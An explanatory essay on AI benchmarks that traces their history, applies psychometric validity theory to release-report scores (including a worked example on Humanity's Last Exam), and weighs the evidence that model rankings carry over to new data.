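# Do shared AI benchmarks measure capability, or reflect commercial and reputational pressure?

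## What is a shared benchmark, and how far do developers use the same ones?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. When a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google brings out a new model, it publishes a release report, which may be a blog post, paper or "system card", with a table of benchmark scores, usually beside the scores of rival models. Many of the same benchmarks appear in different companies' tables. Readers tend to take the scores as evidence of what the models can do, and a benchmark's repeated use as a sign that it is a good test. Whether they are right depends on what the benchmarks measure and why companies choose them.

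### The parts of a benchmark

MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1998, is one of the simplest benchmarks. Each item is a small greyscale picture of a digit, such as a 7, stored with the right answer. The model receives the picture and names a digit from zero to nine. It gets one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, and its benchmark score is the average over all the items. The best current methods reach about 99.87%, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025). That is about 13 mistakes on MNIST's 10,000 test pictures.

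Freiesleben and Zezulka count four components in a benchmark of this kind: a problem to solve, a standard dataset split into training and testing parts, a scoring metric, and a leaderboard (a public ranking of models by score). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler definition, a dataset paired with a scoring metric. The simpler definition fits today's language models better, because developers train them on enormous general collections of text and code and use most of the benchmarks in release reports only for testing.

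A language model also needs a harness, which is the software, prompts and tools used to run it on the test. The harness hardly matters for MNIST, but it matters a lot for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 tasks at a computer's command line. There, the harness starts a sealed virtual machine, passes the instructions to the model, carries out the commands the model writes, and then checks the result. Somebody has to decide how long the model may reason, which tools it gets and how many attempts count. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) cites earlier measurements showing that repeating a test with identical prompts can move a score by 1 to 3 points, and switching harness can move it by more than 5. If two models are three points apart, the choice of harness may reverse their order.

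### How common tests became the norm

The practice of testing everyone on the same data arose because staff at the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had no good way of telling whether AI researchers were making progress. DARPA paid for much of early AI research, and the researchers promised a great deal. In 1966, for example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set a group of students to build a large part of a working visual system in one summer. Researchers failed to keep such promises, and the government cut funding.

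In the late 1980s, DARPA adopted the common task method. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the agency replaced grand goals with narrow, well-defined problems, published data that anyone could use to build a model, and scored the results on data the builders had not seen. Bill Highleyman had set out much of this approach in a 1959 thesis on reading handwritten characters, and had mailed his dataset to other researchers. DARPA had the money and authority to make the method the norm. It began as an aid to funding decisions, but machine learning researchers now justify a new method mainly by showing that it beats the previous best score.

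DARPA's version used a common test and kept the test data out of competitors' reach. Release reports still use common tests, but the data is less protected, because anyone can download the items of many leading benchmarks, and the company that built the model usually runs the test itself.

### Who writes, runs and reads the tests

Academics wrote many of the best-known benchmarks, but AI developers, nonprofits and data and research firms now write them too. OpenAI wrote BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 hard web-search questions, and GDPval, which consists of tasks from paid occupations. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI assembled Humanity's Last Exam. AIME, which is regularly used to test mathematics, is a contest for American school students. In November 2026, SemiAnalysis, a research firm with a subscription newsletter, released GDPx, a set of 206 tasks it made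 with 14 data partners (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). The research institute Epoch AI has come closest to testing ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the institute's own office, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

Whoever runs a test generally pays for it, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that a round of evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days. The employers and backers of a benchmark's authors, who sometimes include AI companies, pay for writing the questions. A few outside organisations test models at scale. One of them, Artificial Analysis, reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* that Anthropic's model scored 65 on the company's Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks, at a cost of $26.54 per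 task.

However, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. It is less clear how often that party is the developer. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that roughly half of the scores in their own collection come from outside the model's provider, but also that roughly four in five come from the provider's own materials. These figures appear to conflict, and the paper does not explain the difference. Both might be true if many of the scores are ones that a company published for a rival's model.

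Reuel and colleagues list deployment decisions, regulatory assessments and scientific claims as uses of benchmark scores. Desai and colleagues add research priorities and the wider story of AI progress. Governments have begun to take an interest as funders. In *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), Agarwal and Jain, who work at an Indian government authority, recommend that models with substantial public support publish scores on a specified set of tests. Journalists and newsletter writers use tables of scores to judge models, as when SemiAnalysis announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra "takes the crown". Investors see the same tables, but none of these studies measured how much weight investors give them.

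Companies encourage broad readings of benchmark results. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says in its summary that Fable 5.2 "sets a new bar in coding, finance, and the sciences". This is a capability claim, which concerns what a model can do beyond the items it was tested on.

### How much the release reports overlap

The amount of overlap depends a good deal on how one counts. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, needed a list of tests that matter to leading developers, so that they could check the items for faults. They took five release reports from March and April 2026: Anthropic's Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and three Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM-5.1, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax's M2.7. From each they extracted every benchmark in the headline tables. They merged different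 spellings and variants of one name, kept whatever at least two of the five reports cited, and then removed duplicates and tests outside the scope of their audit. They name twelve of these frontier benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What an item asks for | Items |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair a fault in an open-source Python project | 500 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | The same, in other programming languages | 300 |
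| Terminal-Bench 2 | Complete a job at the command line | 89 |
| BrowseComp | Find an obscure fact on the web | 1,266 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operate a desktop computer | 369 |
| τ²-bench Telecom | Resolve a phone customer's problem | 114 |
| Toolathlon | Carry out a long task across several applications | 108 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer an expert-level academic question | 2,500 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | Solve an olympiad mathematics problem | 400 |
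| MMMU-Pro | Answer a university-level question about an image | 1,730 |
| GDPval | Produce a piece of professional work | 220 |
| Finance Agent v1.1 | Research a financial question | 537 |

The item counts for BrowseComp and Finance Agent come from Zeng and Papailiopoulos, and the rest come from Wang and colleagues. Because the benchmarks differ in size, solving one more task adds over a point to a Terminal-Bench 2 score but 0.04 of a point to a Humanity's Last Exam score.

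Directly competing companies on two continents report a recognisable common core of benchmarks. Much of it consists of agent tasks, in which the model acts over many steps instead of answering a question. However, the filter requires a benchmark to appear in only two of the five reports, so one that passes can be missing from the other three. The sample also leaves out Google, xAI and Meta. Wang and colleagues acknowledge assuming that a test carries real weight as evidence of capability if several developers chose it independently. Whether such choices are independent is a large part of the dispute, since every developer can read its rivals' tables before drawing up its own.

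Desai and colleagues started with 56 benchmarks they had assembled for their own study and looked for them in eleven commercial releases by six companies, dated April 2025 to March 2026. Eight of the eleven reported MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across academic subjects, or its harder successor MMLU-Pro. Three reported BBQ, a test of social bias, and in two of those it was the only bias benchmark. One xAI release used a sycophancy test and WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. Two releases used none of the 56. Agreement appears much weaker here than in the table above, partly because they left out any benchmark that needs more than a single exchange with the model, which excludes most of the agent tasks in that table. Their count is more informative about safety, which 39 of the 56 benchmarks address, and hardly any of those appeared in more than one release.

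In the widest count, Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks up to May 2026, from release reports and leaderboards. Of the 59,408 possible pairings, 7.6% had a score. At most 42 models had scores on the same four benchmarks, and at most six on the same thirteen. By late August the collection had grown to 283 models and 712 benchmarks, and the share with scores works out at about 4%, because new tests are arriving faster than anyone runs them. These low shares show that a reader can compare only a small part of the field on equal terms. They don't measure how far current competitors differ in their choice of benchmarks, since the collection mixes old and new models, and nobody goes back to run a 2026 agent test on a small model from 2023.

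The leading developers do not all share a single set of benchmarks. Agarwal and Jain compared four top-ranked models of August 2026: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. Developers reported BrowseComp scores for three of the four models, and reported scores on the cybersecurity tests in the comparison for only two. Agarwal and Jain say that developers publish the benchmarks that show their own model's strengths. That is plausible, but their data cannot establish it, because a missing score may equally mean that nobody ran the test or that it cost too much.

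Scores reported under the same or similar benchmark names may not be comparable, so counting shared names gives only an upper limit on how far developers' measurements overlap. SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified are different tests, and scores from different releases of Terminal-Bench are not comparable. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems. The score actually comes from Artificial Analysis's run of MATH-500, which uses only 500 of those problems. Even when several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, their results differed by more than Reuel and colleagues' 5% threshold in about half the cases.

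### How a shared test wears out

Three terms recur in arguments about whether a common benchmark still works.

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. It is a constant risk when the items are on the public internet and developers train on text from it. A contaminated model may recall an answer it could not have worked out, and its score then overstates how well it would do on new items of the same kind.

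A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so close to the ceiling that the test no longer separates them. MNIST is the standard example. MMLU is also saturated, with several leading models above 90%. Agarwal and Jain found no MMLU score in the reports for their four frontier models, though one report still included MMLU-Pro. They caution that a company may drop a test for strategic reasons or to save money, so its absence does not prove that the test was saturated. This caution applies to every count above.

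Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart first observed this in 1975, about monetary policy. A school that drills its pupils on past papers may raise their marks more than their understanding. Similarly, a developer can raise a model's score more than its capability by training it heavily on tasks that resemble the benchmark. Unlike contamination, this doesn't require any benchmark items to leak. Developers are more tempted to do it when readers care more about a particular score.

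### Two explanations

There are two possible explanations for why competing companies report so many of the same tests. One is that developers choose benchmarks that measure well, meaning that they are hard enough, have answers a computer can check, and track something people want to know about models. The other is that reporting these tests brings commercial or reputational advantage. A high score on a famous test attracts customers and press, and a company that omits a score all its rivals report faces awkward questions, so it may report the test regardless of what its engineers think of it.

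These explanations are compatible. A company can adopt a well-made test only because its model leads on it. A test that the field adopted for its merits can also become so valuable as advertising that developers begin to train for it. Their relative importance may differ between benchmarks, and may change over time for a single benchmark.

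## What must be true for a score to support a claim about capability?

Judging whether developers choose benchmarks that measure well requires a standard for good measurement. Psychologists have worked on such a standard since the 1950s because, like people who test AI models, they can't directly observe what they want to measure. They have to infer intelligence or anxiety from answers to questions, and they call the soundness of such inferences validity. On the account that now dominates educational testing, validity is a property of a particular inference from a score, so one test can support some conclusions but not others. For example, MNIST scores are good evidence of how well a program reads single handwritten digits, but poor evidence of how well it reads a doctor's letter.

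### How psychologists came to define validity

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of construct validity in 1955. A construct is the abstract quality a tester wants to measure, such as anxiety or reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting the scores as a measure of that quality. Cronbach and Meehl focused on qualities for which there is no accepted measure to check a test against. An employer can check a typing test by counting the words a new typist produces, but a psychologist has no comparable way to check an anxiety questionnaire.

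Their solution was to write down how the construct should relate to other constructs and to observable things, and then test these predictions. If a questionnaire measures anxiety, its scores should rise before surgery, be higher among patients in treatment for anxiety, and correlate only weakly with vocabulary. When a prediction fails, the questionnaire or the theory may be flawed.

This method is hard to apply to language models because it needs a theory of the construct. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that researchers don't know how language models arrive at their answers, or whether the process resembles human thought. A person who can answer graduate physics questions can nearly always do school physics, because people learn physics in roughly that order. Researchers can't safely assume that a model's abilities are related in the same way.

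In the 1980s, Samuel Messick widened the idea of validity to include the consequences of using a test. His work also bears on two ways a test can go wrong. A test can leave out part of what it is meant to measure (construct underrepresentation), as when a mathematics exam contains only algebra. It can also measure something else (construct irrelevance), as when long, difficult sentences make a mathematics exam partly a test of reading. An irrelevant factor can raise or lower scores, which makes it hard to spot. For example, an AI agent's score falls if the harness cuts the agent off too early, and rises if the agent can find the answer key on the web.

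Michael Kane's 2013 account treats validity as a matter of argument. A tester first states the conclusion and the assumptions that would justify it, then examines the assumptions. Kane compares the steps of the argument to the spans of a bridge. If one step fails, the conclusion is unsupported, however strong the others are.

Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden proposed a rival view in 2004. They hold that a test is valid only if the quality it is meant to measure exists and differences in that quality cause differences in the scores. A thermometer is valid because temperature moves the mercury, whatever anyone concludes from the reading. Successful prediction isn't enough on this view. Children's shoe sizes predict their reading ability because both increase with age, but reading ability doesn't affect shoe size, so shoe size isn't a valid test of reading. Similarly,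 if models score well on a reasoning benchmark because they remember similar questions, the benchmark does not measure reasoning, even if the top-scoring models are also the most useful.

Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two views as compatible. Borsboom and colleagues explain what it means for a test to measure something, while Kane explains how to justify a conclusion from its scores. That seems right, but the choice between the views still makes a practical difference. A developer can defend a modest claim, such as "this model answers most questions of this kind", without a theory of what happens inside the model. A claim that the model reasons well also raises the question of what causes the scores.

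### From the test items to others like them

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply Kane's approach to benchmarks. They start with the smallest useful inference, which runs from the items in a test to other items of the same kind. Suppose a benchmark has $n$ items, each with an input $x_i$ and a right answer $y_i$. The model $f$ produces the answer $f(x_i)$, and the scoring rule $\ell$ turns any mismatch into a number. The empirical error is the average over the items:

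$$\hat{R}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

On a right-or-wrong test, $\ell$ is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a mistake, so the empirical error is the share of wrong answers. A model that misclassifies 13 of MNIST's 10,000 test images has an empirical error of 0.0013.

People rarely care about those particular pictures. They want the expected error, which is the average over all the items that could have come from the same source:

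$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are a randomly drawn item and its answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over every possible draw. Nobody can calculate this number, because nobody has all the items. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together make the empirical error a good estimate of it:

- The test data are independent of the model. Contamination breaks this condition.
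- The items are independent random draws from a single distribution. A benchmark breaks this condition if its authors pick items for being unusual, or write many near-copies of one question.
- There are enough items for chance differences to average out.

These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. For example, researchers who try many designs against one public test and keep whatever raises the score make their models depend on the test data, even if they never train on it. A score can still support a claim about capability with some of this dependence, but the margin of error grows and the test needs more items.

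No one can check the sampling condition directly, and it is probably the hardest of the three to meet when testing language models. The digits in MNIST came from identifiable groups of writers, so "more digits like these" has a fairly clear meaning. The meaning of "more expert questions like these" is much less clear.

### Larger conclusions need more assumptions

Freiesleben and Zezulka express the general pattern in one line:

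$$M(F)\wedge A\rightarrow I$$

$M(F)$ stands for the measured scores of a set of models $F$, $A$ for the assumptions, and $I$ for the inference. The line means that the measurements and the assumptions together imply the inference. Two readers who accept every number in a release report can still disagree about the model if they accept different assumptions.

They recommend a procedure of four steps, which they take from educational testing:

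1. Define the intended inference, including the construct and how widely the conclusion should apply.
2. Specify the conditions that would make the inference valid.
3. Gather evidence for and against each condition.
4. Constrain the inference to what the evidence supports, and repeat the procedure if necessary.

In practice, a tester breaks a large conclusion into smaller inferences and checks each one separately. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe five such inferences, and the table below applies them to a program that scores 99.87% on MNIST.

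| Inference | Conclusion about the program | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | It would read about 99.87% of new MNIST-style digits | The three conditions above |
| Extrapolation | It would do as well on other collections of digits | Scores stay stable across datasets, related problems and scoring rules |
| Conceptualisation | It is good at reading handwritten digits | The items and the scoring rule represent the task fairly |
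| Predictability | No program could do much better | Researchers have tried varied methods, with enough data and the relevant information |
| Decision | A bank should use it to read cheques | The decision serves its purpose, is fair and does no wider harm |

Inferring low capability from a low score also requires assumptions. In 2017, researchers entered 160 models in a competition to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out, using survey data on their families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best prediction of school grades scored 0.19.

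Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that predictions of such outcomes from the data usually available are very likely to be poor, not that prediction is impossible. The survey covered only 4,242 families but recorded 12,942 features, which is very little data for so many variables. Later interviews also revealed influences the survey had missed, such as one girl's strong network of support outside her family. The same caution applies when a model fails a benchmark, since it might have passed with another harness.

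### Four kinds of validity

Testers distinguish several kinds of evidence relevant to these inferences, and the four below matter most for capability claims. Testers also ask whether tests of one construct agree more with each other than with tests of other constructs (convergent and discriminant validity).

Content validity is the degree to which a test's items cover the capability it is meant to measure and leave out anything irrelevant. ImageNet, for years the leading test of image recognition, requires a model to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Its organisers included 90 breeds of dog to make the test harder. Being unusually good at telling dog breeds apart therefore helps a model more on the test than in most uses of image recognition.

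External validity is the degree to which a result holds on other data, tasks and settings. Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested this for ImageNet in 2019 by collecting new photographs in the same way as the originals. Well-known models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, although their ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues suspected that slight differences in how they had collected the photographs caused the drop. Newer models lost less accuracy than older ones, which should not have happened if the cause were overuse of the original test. If they were right, scores can shift considerably even when researchers carefully try to reproduce how a test's data was collected.

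Criterion validity is the degree to which scores track an outcome that people care about independently of the test. If a software company claims that a coding agent saves its customers time, the criterion is the time saved on real projects. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites work by Meimandi and colleagues, who found that evaluations of AI agents systematically fail to support the productivity claims based on them. This is also a problem of content, because it concerns which qualities the evaluations measure. For example, a benchmark that records only whether the agent finished the job leaves out the hours someone may then spend checking the work.

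Consequential validity concerns the effects of measuring and of using the results. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a measure for detecting text that demeans social groups. A company that uses it to block such text may also block a disabled user who wants help writing about their own experience. Whether such effects belong under validity is disputed. Borsboom and colleagues hold that harm is a reason not to use a test but doesn't settle whether the test measures what it should, while Kane and Messick count consequences as part of the evaluation. The disagreement matters less for benchmarks than it may appear, because Goodhart's law describes an effect of using scores that also changes what later scores measure.

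### From a concept to a number

Most of the difficulty can arise before anyone writes a test item. Wallach and colleagues divide measurement into four levels, adapting a 2001 scheme by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. According to *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024), Adcock and Collier thought their colleagues paid too little attention to whether their measurements reflected the concepts they named.

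The background concept is the loose collection of things people mean by a term such as "mathematical reasoning". The systematised concept is one explicit definition of that term, which specifies what a tester would have to observe. The measurement instrument is everything used to turn this definition into numbers, including questions, instructions to graders and scoring rules. The measurements are the resulting numbers.

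Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often go straight from a broad concept to a test without first specifying what the concept covers. The MATH paper, for example, describes its subject as problem-solving ability, while the paper on FrontierMath, a much harder benchmark, focuses on what AI could contribute to mathematical research. Readers may take both as tests of mathematical reasoning, but a model could be good at solving the problems it is given and still judge poorly which problems are worth posing.

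Separating the levels also separates disagreements about the definition from disagreements about how the benchmark implements it. A mathematician who can't program can point out that a definition of mathematical reasoning leaves out the choice of problems, and an engineer can check whether the grading software marks 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer. If the only written definition is the benchmark's code and data, the mathematician will find it hard to challenge.

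### A worked example: Claude Fable 5.2 on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a useful case because its name and difficulty encourage large conclusions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, 2026) describes the test, which was built in response to the saturation of tests such as MMLU. Its 2,500 questions cover more than 100 subjects, according to Epoch AI. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest require a short, exact answer. *ReThinker* (2026) reports that most models scored below 10% when the test was new.

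In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% "with tools" on a test of "Multidisciplinary reasoning". The comparison table on the model's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists scores of 67.7% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, 65.6% for its earlier Fable 5.1, and 57.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The first step is to define the inference. Suppose a reader concludes from Fable 5.2's score on *Humanity's Last Exam* that it can do expert-level work across the academic disciplines. In Wallach and colleagues' terms, expert-level work is the background concept. The systematised concept behind the test is much narrower, roughly the ability to give the right final answer to a specialist question that has exactly one. The reader's conclusion also goes further than that of Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), who limit their claim to closed-ended academic questions and caution that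 a high score would not by itself show an ability to do research independently.

The second step is to specify the conditions the claim depends on. The system must score about as well on new questions of the same kind, and the questions must represent the disciplines fairly. The system that Anthropic tested must be the one the reader has in mind. Above all, systems that do well on closed questions must also tend to do well at the less tidy things experts do, such as deciding what to investigate and noticing that a result looks wrong.

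The third step is to gather evidence, and the number of questions is the easiest part to check. If $p$ is the share of correct answers and the questions are independent draws, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score, is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.742\times 0.258}{2500}}\approx 0.0088$$

The standard error is about 0.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from 72.5% to 75.9%. The same score on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 would have a standard error of about 4.6 points.

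Some of the questions share an author, so they are not fully independent. According to Scale Labs, nearly 1,000 contributors wrote them, about two and a half each on average. Suppose every contributor wrote the same number, and a model got either all or none of each contributor's questions right. The test would then be equivalent to about 1,000 independent questions, and the standard error would still be only 1.4 points. Chance in which questions were chosen accounts for a small part of the uncertainty about this score.

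Sampling error matters more when two models' scores are close. Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by 6.5 points, about five times the standard error of the difference (1.3 points). Opus 5.5 leads Fable 5.1 by 2.1 points, only about one and a half times the standard error of that difference. Since all the models answered the same questions, someone with the question-by-question results could compare them more precisely.

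The way the makers collected the questions is a larger problem. They offered a $500,000 prize pool, with $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and they rejected questions that the AI models of the time could answer. This was a sensible way to make a hard test, but it did not produce a random sample of what experts need to know. It favoured questions with short, checkable answers that the models of 2024 happened to get wrong, and it guaranteed low scores at the start. Some of the later rise would have occurred even if those models had missed the questions only by chance and later models were no more capable.

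The mix of subjects is also uneven. *ReThinker* counts 976 mathematics questions among the 2,158 that need no image, or 45%. Computer science and biology with medicine follow at about 10% each. If the whole test has a similar mix, a model could score 74.2% by answering every mathematics question correctly and only 53% of the others. Another model could score 74.2% in every subject, which would be much better evidence of multidisciplinary reasoning, but the two totals would be the same. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) makes this argument about benchmarks in general and assembles 10.7 million individual responses from 444 models so that others can examine what the totals hide.

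The model may also not be independent of the test, since the 2,500 questions are public and a model with web search may find pages that discuss them. *Humanity’s Last Exam*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes the precautions the company took in April 2026. Anthropic blocked known sources of the questions, had another model read every transcript for signs of a retrieved answer, and marked confirmed cases wrong. Mythos Preview scored 64.7% with tools and 56.8% without. These precautions don't help if the answers were already in the model's training data. Phan and colleagues kept a private set of questions to detect this, because a model that had only memorised the public ones should do noticeably worse on it.

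Anthropic also measured the 74.2% with safeguards on. When those safeguards flag a question about biology or cybersecurity, an Opus model may answer in place of Fable, so the score may combine the two models' answers. Safeguards can have a considerable effect. In outside tests, the earlier Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam and finished with 53%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The combined score is useful to a customer who will use Fable 5.2 with the same safeguards, but a researcher who wants to know what the underlying model can do needs a different score.

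Grading adds a smaller uncertainty. Scale AI uses a language model to compare each response with the official answer, and notes that a different judge model or prompt can change the result in borderline cases, such as answers that differ only by rounding.

The makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, which is one of nine tests in the current Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis. With fewer questions, the standard error of a score of 74.2% rises to about 1.4 points. That small loss of precision is worth accepting if the remaining questions are sounder, because extra questions cannot compensate for a wrong answer key. However, HLE-Diamond still consists of academic questions with set answers, so it still doesn't test whether a model can do expert work.

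The fourth step is to constrain the inference. The evidence supports saying that Fable 5.2, with tools, safeguards and the highest available effort, answers about three-quarters of a hard public set of closed academic questions, and more of them than the other models in Anthropic's table. It probably also supports saying that the model would do well on new questions of the same type, though perhaps not at 74%. The conclusion about expert-level work needs separate evidence, of kinds that the 2,500 questions cannot provide:

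- scores on unpublished questions, from experts who did not first check them against AI models, with separate results for each subject
- specialists' judgements of the reasoning behind the model's correct answers, since exact-answer grading gives full marks for a right answer reached by a bad argument
- blind comparisons of the model's work with that of professionals, on assignments where part of the job is to decide what the question is
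- results for many models on both the exam and real work, to find out whether the first predicts the second

Anthropic's own table contains a little evidence of the last kind in its results on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark made from real freelance projects. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on it. The two percentages are on different scales, so the gap between 74 and 41 means little by itself, but comparing models is more informative. Fable 5.2 leads on both tests. GPT-6 Astra trails Fable 5.1 by 8.4 points on the exam but scored higher on the freelance projects, 20.8% to 17.9%. That 2.9-point difference could easily be chance, and the table covers only four models, three of them from one company, which is too few to establish how well the exam predicts paid work.

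## Why should developers share benchmarks at all?

Sharing a test has some benefits even if the test isn't especially good. If OpenAI reported only AIME scores and Anthropic reported only FrontierMath scores, nobody could tell whose model was better at mathematics, because FrontierMath is much harder. A customer choosing between two models needs results from the same test, and usually cares more about the comparison than about either score.

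Shared benchmarks also let rivals check each other's claims. Reuel and colleagues found that published results for the same model and metric often disagree, which they could discover only because several organisations had run the same benchmark. Without a standard test, a researcher can more easily arrange a good result. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021), though mostly critical of benchmarks, describes this problem in research on recommender systems, where no set of tests has become standard. Researchers there can choose the benchmark and the experimental setup to suit their own model.

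Heavy use also exposes faults in benchmarks. Dehghani and colleagues cite an audit that found wrong labels in ten of the most widely used test sets, including on about 6% of ImageNet's validation images. They also describe SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers found that a model could often answer correctly after reading only one of the two. But a known fault may go unfixed, because reviewers keep asking for results on the established test.

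These reasons could lead companies to settle on a mediocre test, because they benefit from using the same test even if it isn't a good one. A stronger defence of benchmarks has to explain why the results are worth comparing.

### Rankings carry over better than scores

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, defends shared benchmarks in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). In an essay for the institute, he accepts most of the usual criticisms, including that benchmarks invite gaming and that scores transfer poorly to the real world. He also points out that researchers ignored the statistical advice to keep test data locked away. They put it online and tuned their models against it for years, which should have made the results worthless, yet image recognition improved enormously over the same period.

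Hardt argues that the ranking of models tends to stay the same on new data, even when their scores change a lot. He therefore regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks.

The best-known evidence is the repeat of ImageNet by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They took their new photographs from the original source, the website Flickr, and paid crowd workers to select the ones that matched each class. They then tested existing models, from the landmark AlexNet of 2012 to the best of 2018, on 10,000 new photographs. The fall in accuracy was equivalent to about five years of progress, but a model's old score predicted its new one closely. In percentages, the relationship was

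$$\text{new accuracy}\approx 1.11\times\text{old accuracy}-20.2$$

For example, the model ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the original test. The formula predicted 66.7% on the new one, and the model scored 67.0%. It ranked 21st on both tests.

A slope above 1 means the newer models lost less accuracy, which is evidence against the idea that years of tuning had spoiled the test. Recht and colleagues found an even steeper slope, 1.69, when they rebuilt CIFAR-10, a test of tiny pictures in ten classes. They acknowledge that tuning might have inflated every model's score by the same amount, but that would not have changed the ranking.

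They also found that scores depend heavily on which photographs the test's makers choose. They assembled three correctly labelled test sets from one pool of candidates, varying how many crowd workers had picked each photograph as an example of its class. Average accuracy was about 14 points higher on the set with the most widely recognised photographs than on the set with the least, roughly the gap between the best and worst neural networks developed after AlexNet.

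Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a thesis supervised by Hardt and Recht, found a similar pattern in language tasks. Miller rebuilt the test set of SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and found no sign that years of reuse had inflated the scores. On passages from other sources, scores fell substantially, but models often kept their ranking. Miller then examined more than 100,000 models under 60 changes of data, mostly in image recognition. Scores on the original data usually predicted scores on the changed data linearly, though the correlation was much weaker for some changes.

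### ImageNot

Recht and colleagues had shown that models trained on ImageNet kept their ranking on similar photographs. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) went further and tested whether the field would have favoured the same model designs if it had spent the decade on a very different benchmark.

Salaudeen and Hardt built a dataset with 1,000 classes and 1,000 examples of each, like ImageNet, but made it different in most other respects. The two datasets have no classes in common. Software selected the pictures from the web by comparing their captions with definitions of the classes, and nobody checked the results, so the labels are much less accurate than ImageNet's. They trained nine well-known designs from scratch on the new data, with a tuning budget fixed in advance so they could not keep adjusting a design until it ranked where they expected.

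The best design scored about 60%, compared with 85% on ImageNet, but all nine designs ranked in the same order on both datasets. Their improvements relative to AlexNet also matched closely. When Salaudeen and Hardt divided each design's accuracy by AlexNet's, the ratios on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99 and a slope of 1.01.

This is strong evidence that progress on ImageNet did not depend on the particular pictures in it. However, the nine designs were all milestones, with some large differences between them. Large differences are more likely than small ones to persist when the data changes. In Recht and colleagues' experiment, the top model fell to third place and the fourth rose to first, although both scored 72.2% on the new test. Release reports mostly compare close competitors, whose order is the most likely to change.

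The nine designs had also all succeeded on ImageNet. Researchers may have abandoned other designs for doing badly on ImageNet, and some of those might have done well on ImageNot. The experiment can't rule this out.

Rankings also do not carry over to every kind of image task. Salaudeen and Hardt cite earlier work by Simon Kornblith and colleagues, who found that rankings did not carry over cleanly to some smaller, older datasets. *LOVM* (2023), a study of how to choose among models that handle both images and text, found that ranking them by ImageNet score did not capture how their order changed from one dataset to another.

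### How a poor measure can still rank models well

A luggage scale that reads three kilos too high still shows which of two suitcases is heavier, but it can't reliably show whether either is under the airline's limit.

Wrong answers in a benchmark's key can have a similar effect. Suppose random answers replace a share $q$ of the correct ones, and a model matches a random answer with probability $c$. A model whose true accuracy is $a$ will then score

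$$(1-q)\,a+q\,c$$

With 1,000 classes, $c$ is about 0.001. If a fifth of the answers are random, a model with a true accuracy of 80% scores 64%, and one with a true accuracy of 70% scores 56%. Both scores are far too low, but the models are still ranked correctly. The gap between them shrinks from ten points to eight, so the test needs more items to detect it reliably. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a page from Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute, reports a related proof that if annotators are unreliable, the best way to rank models is to collect one label per item rather than several.

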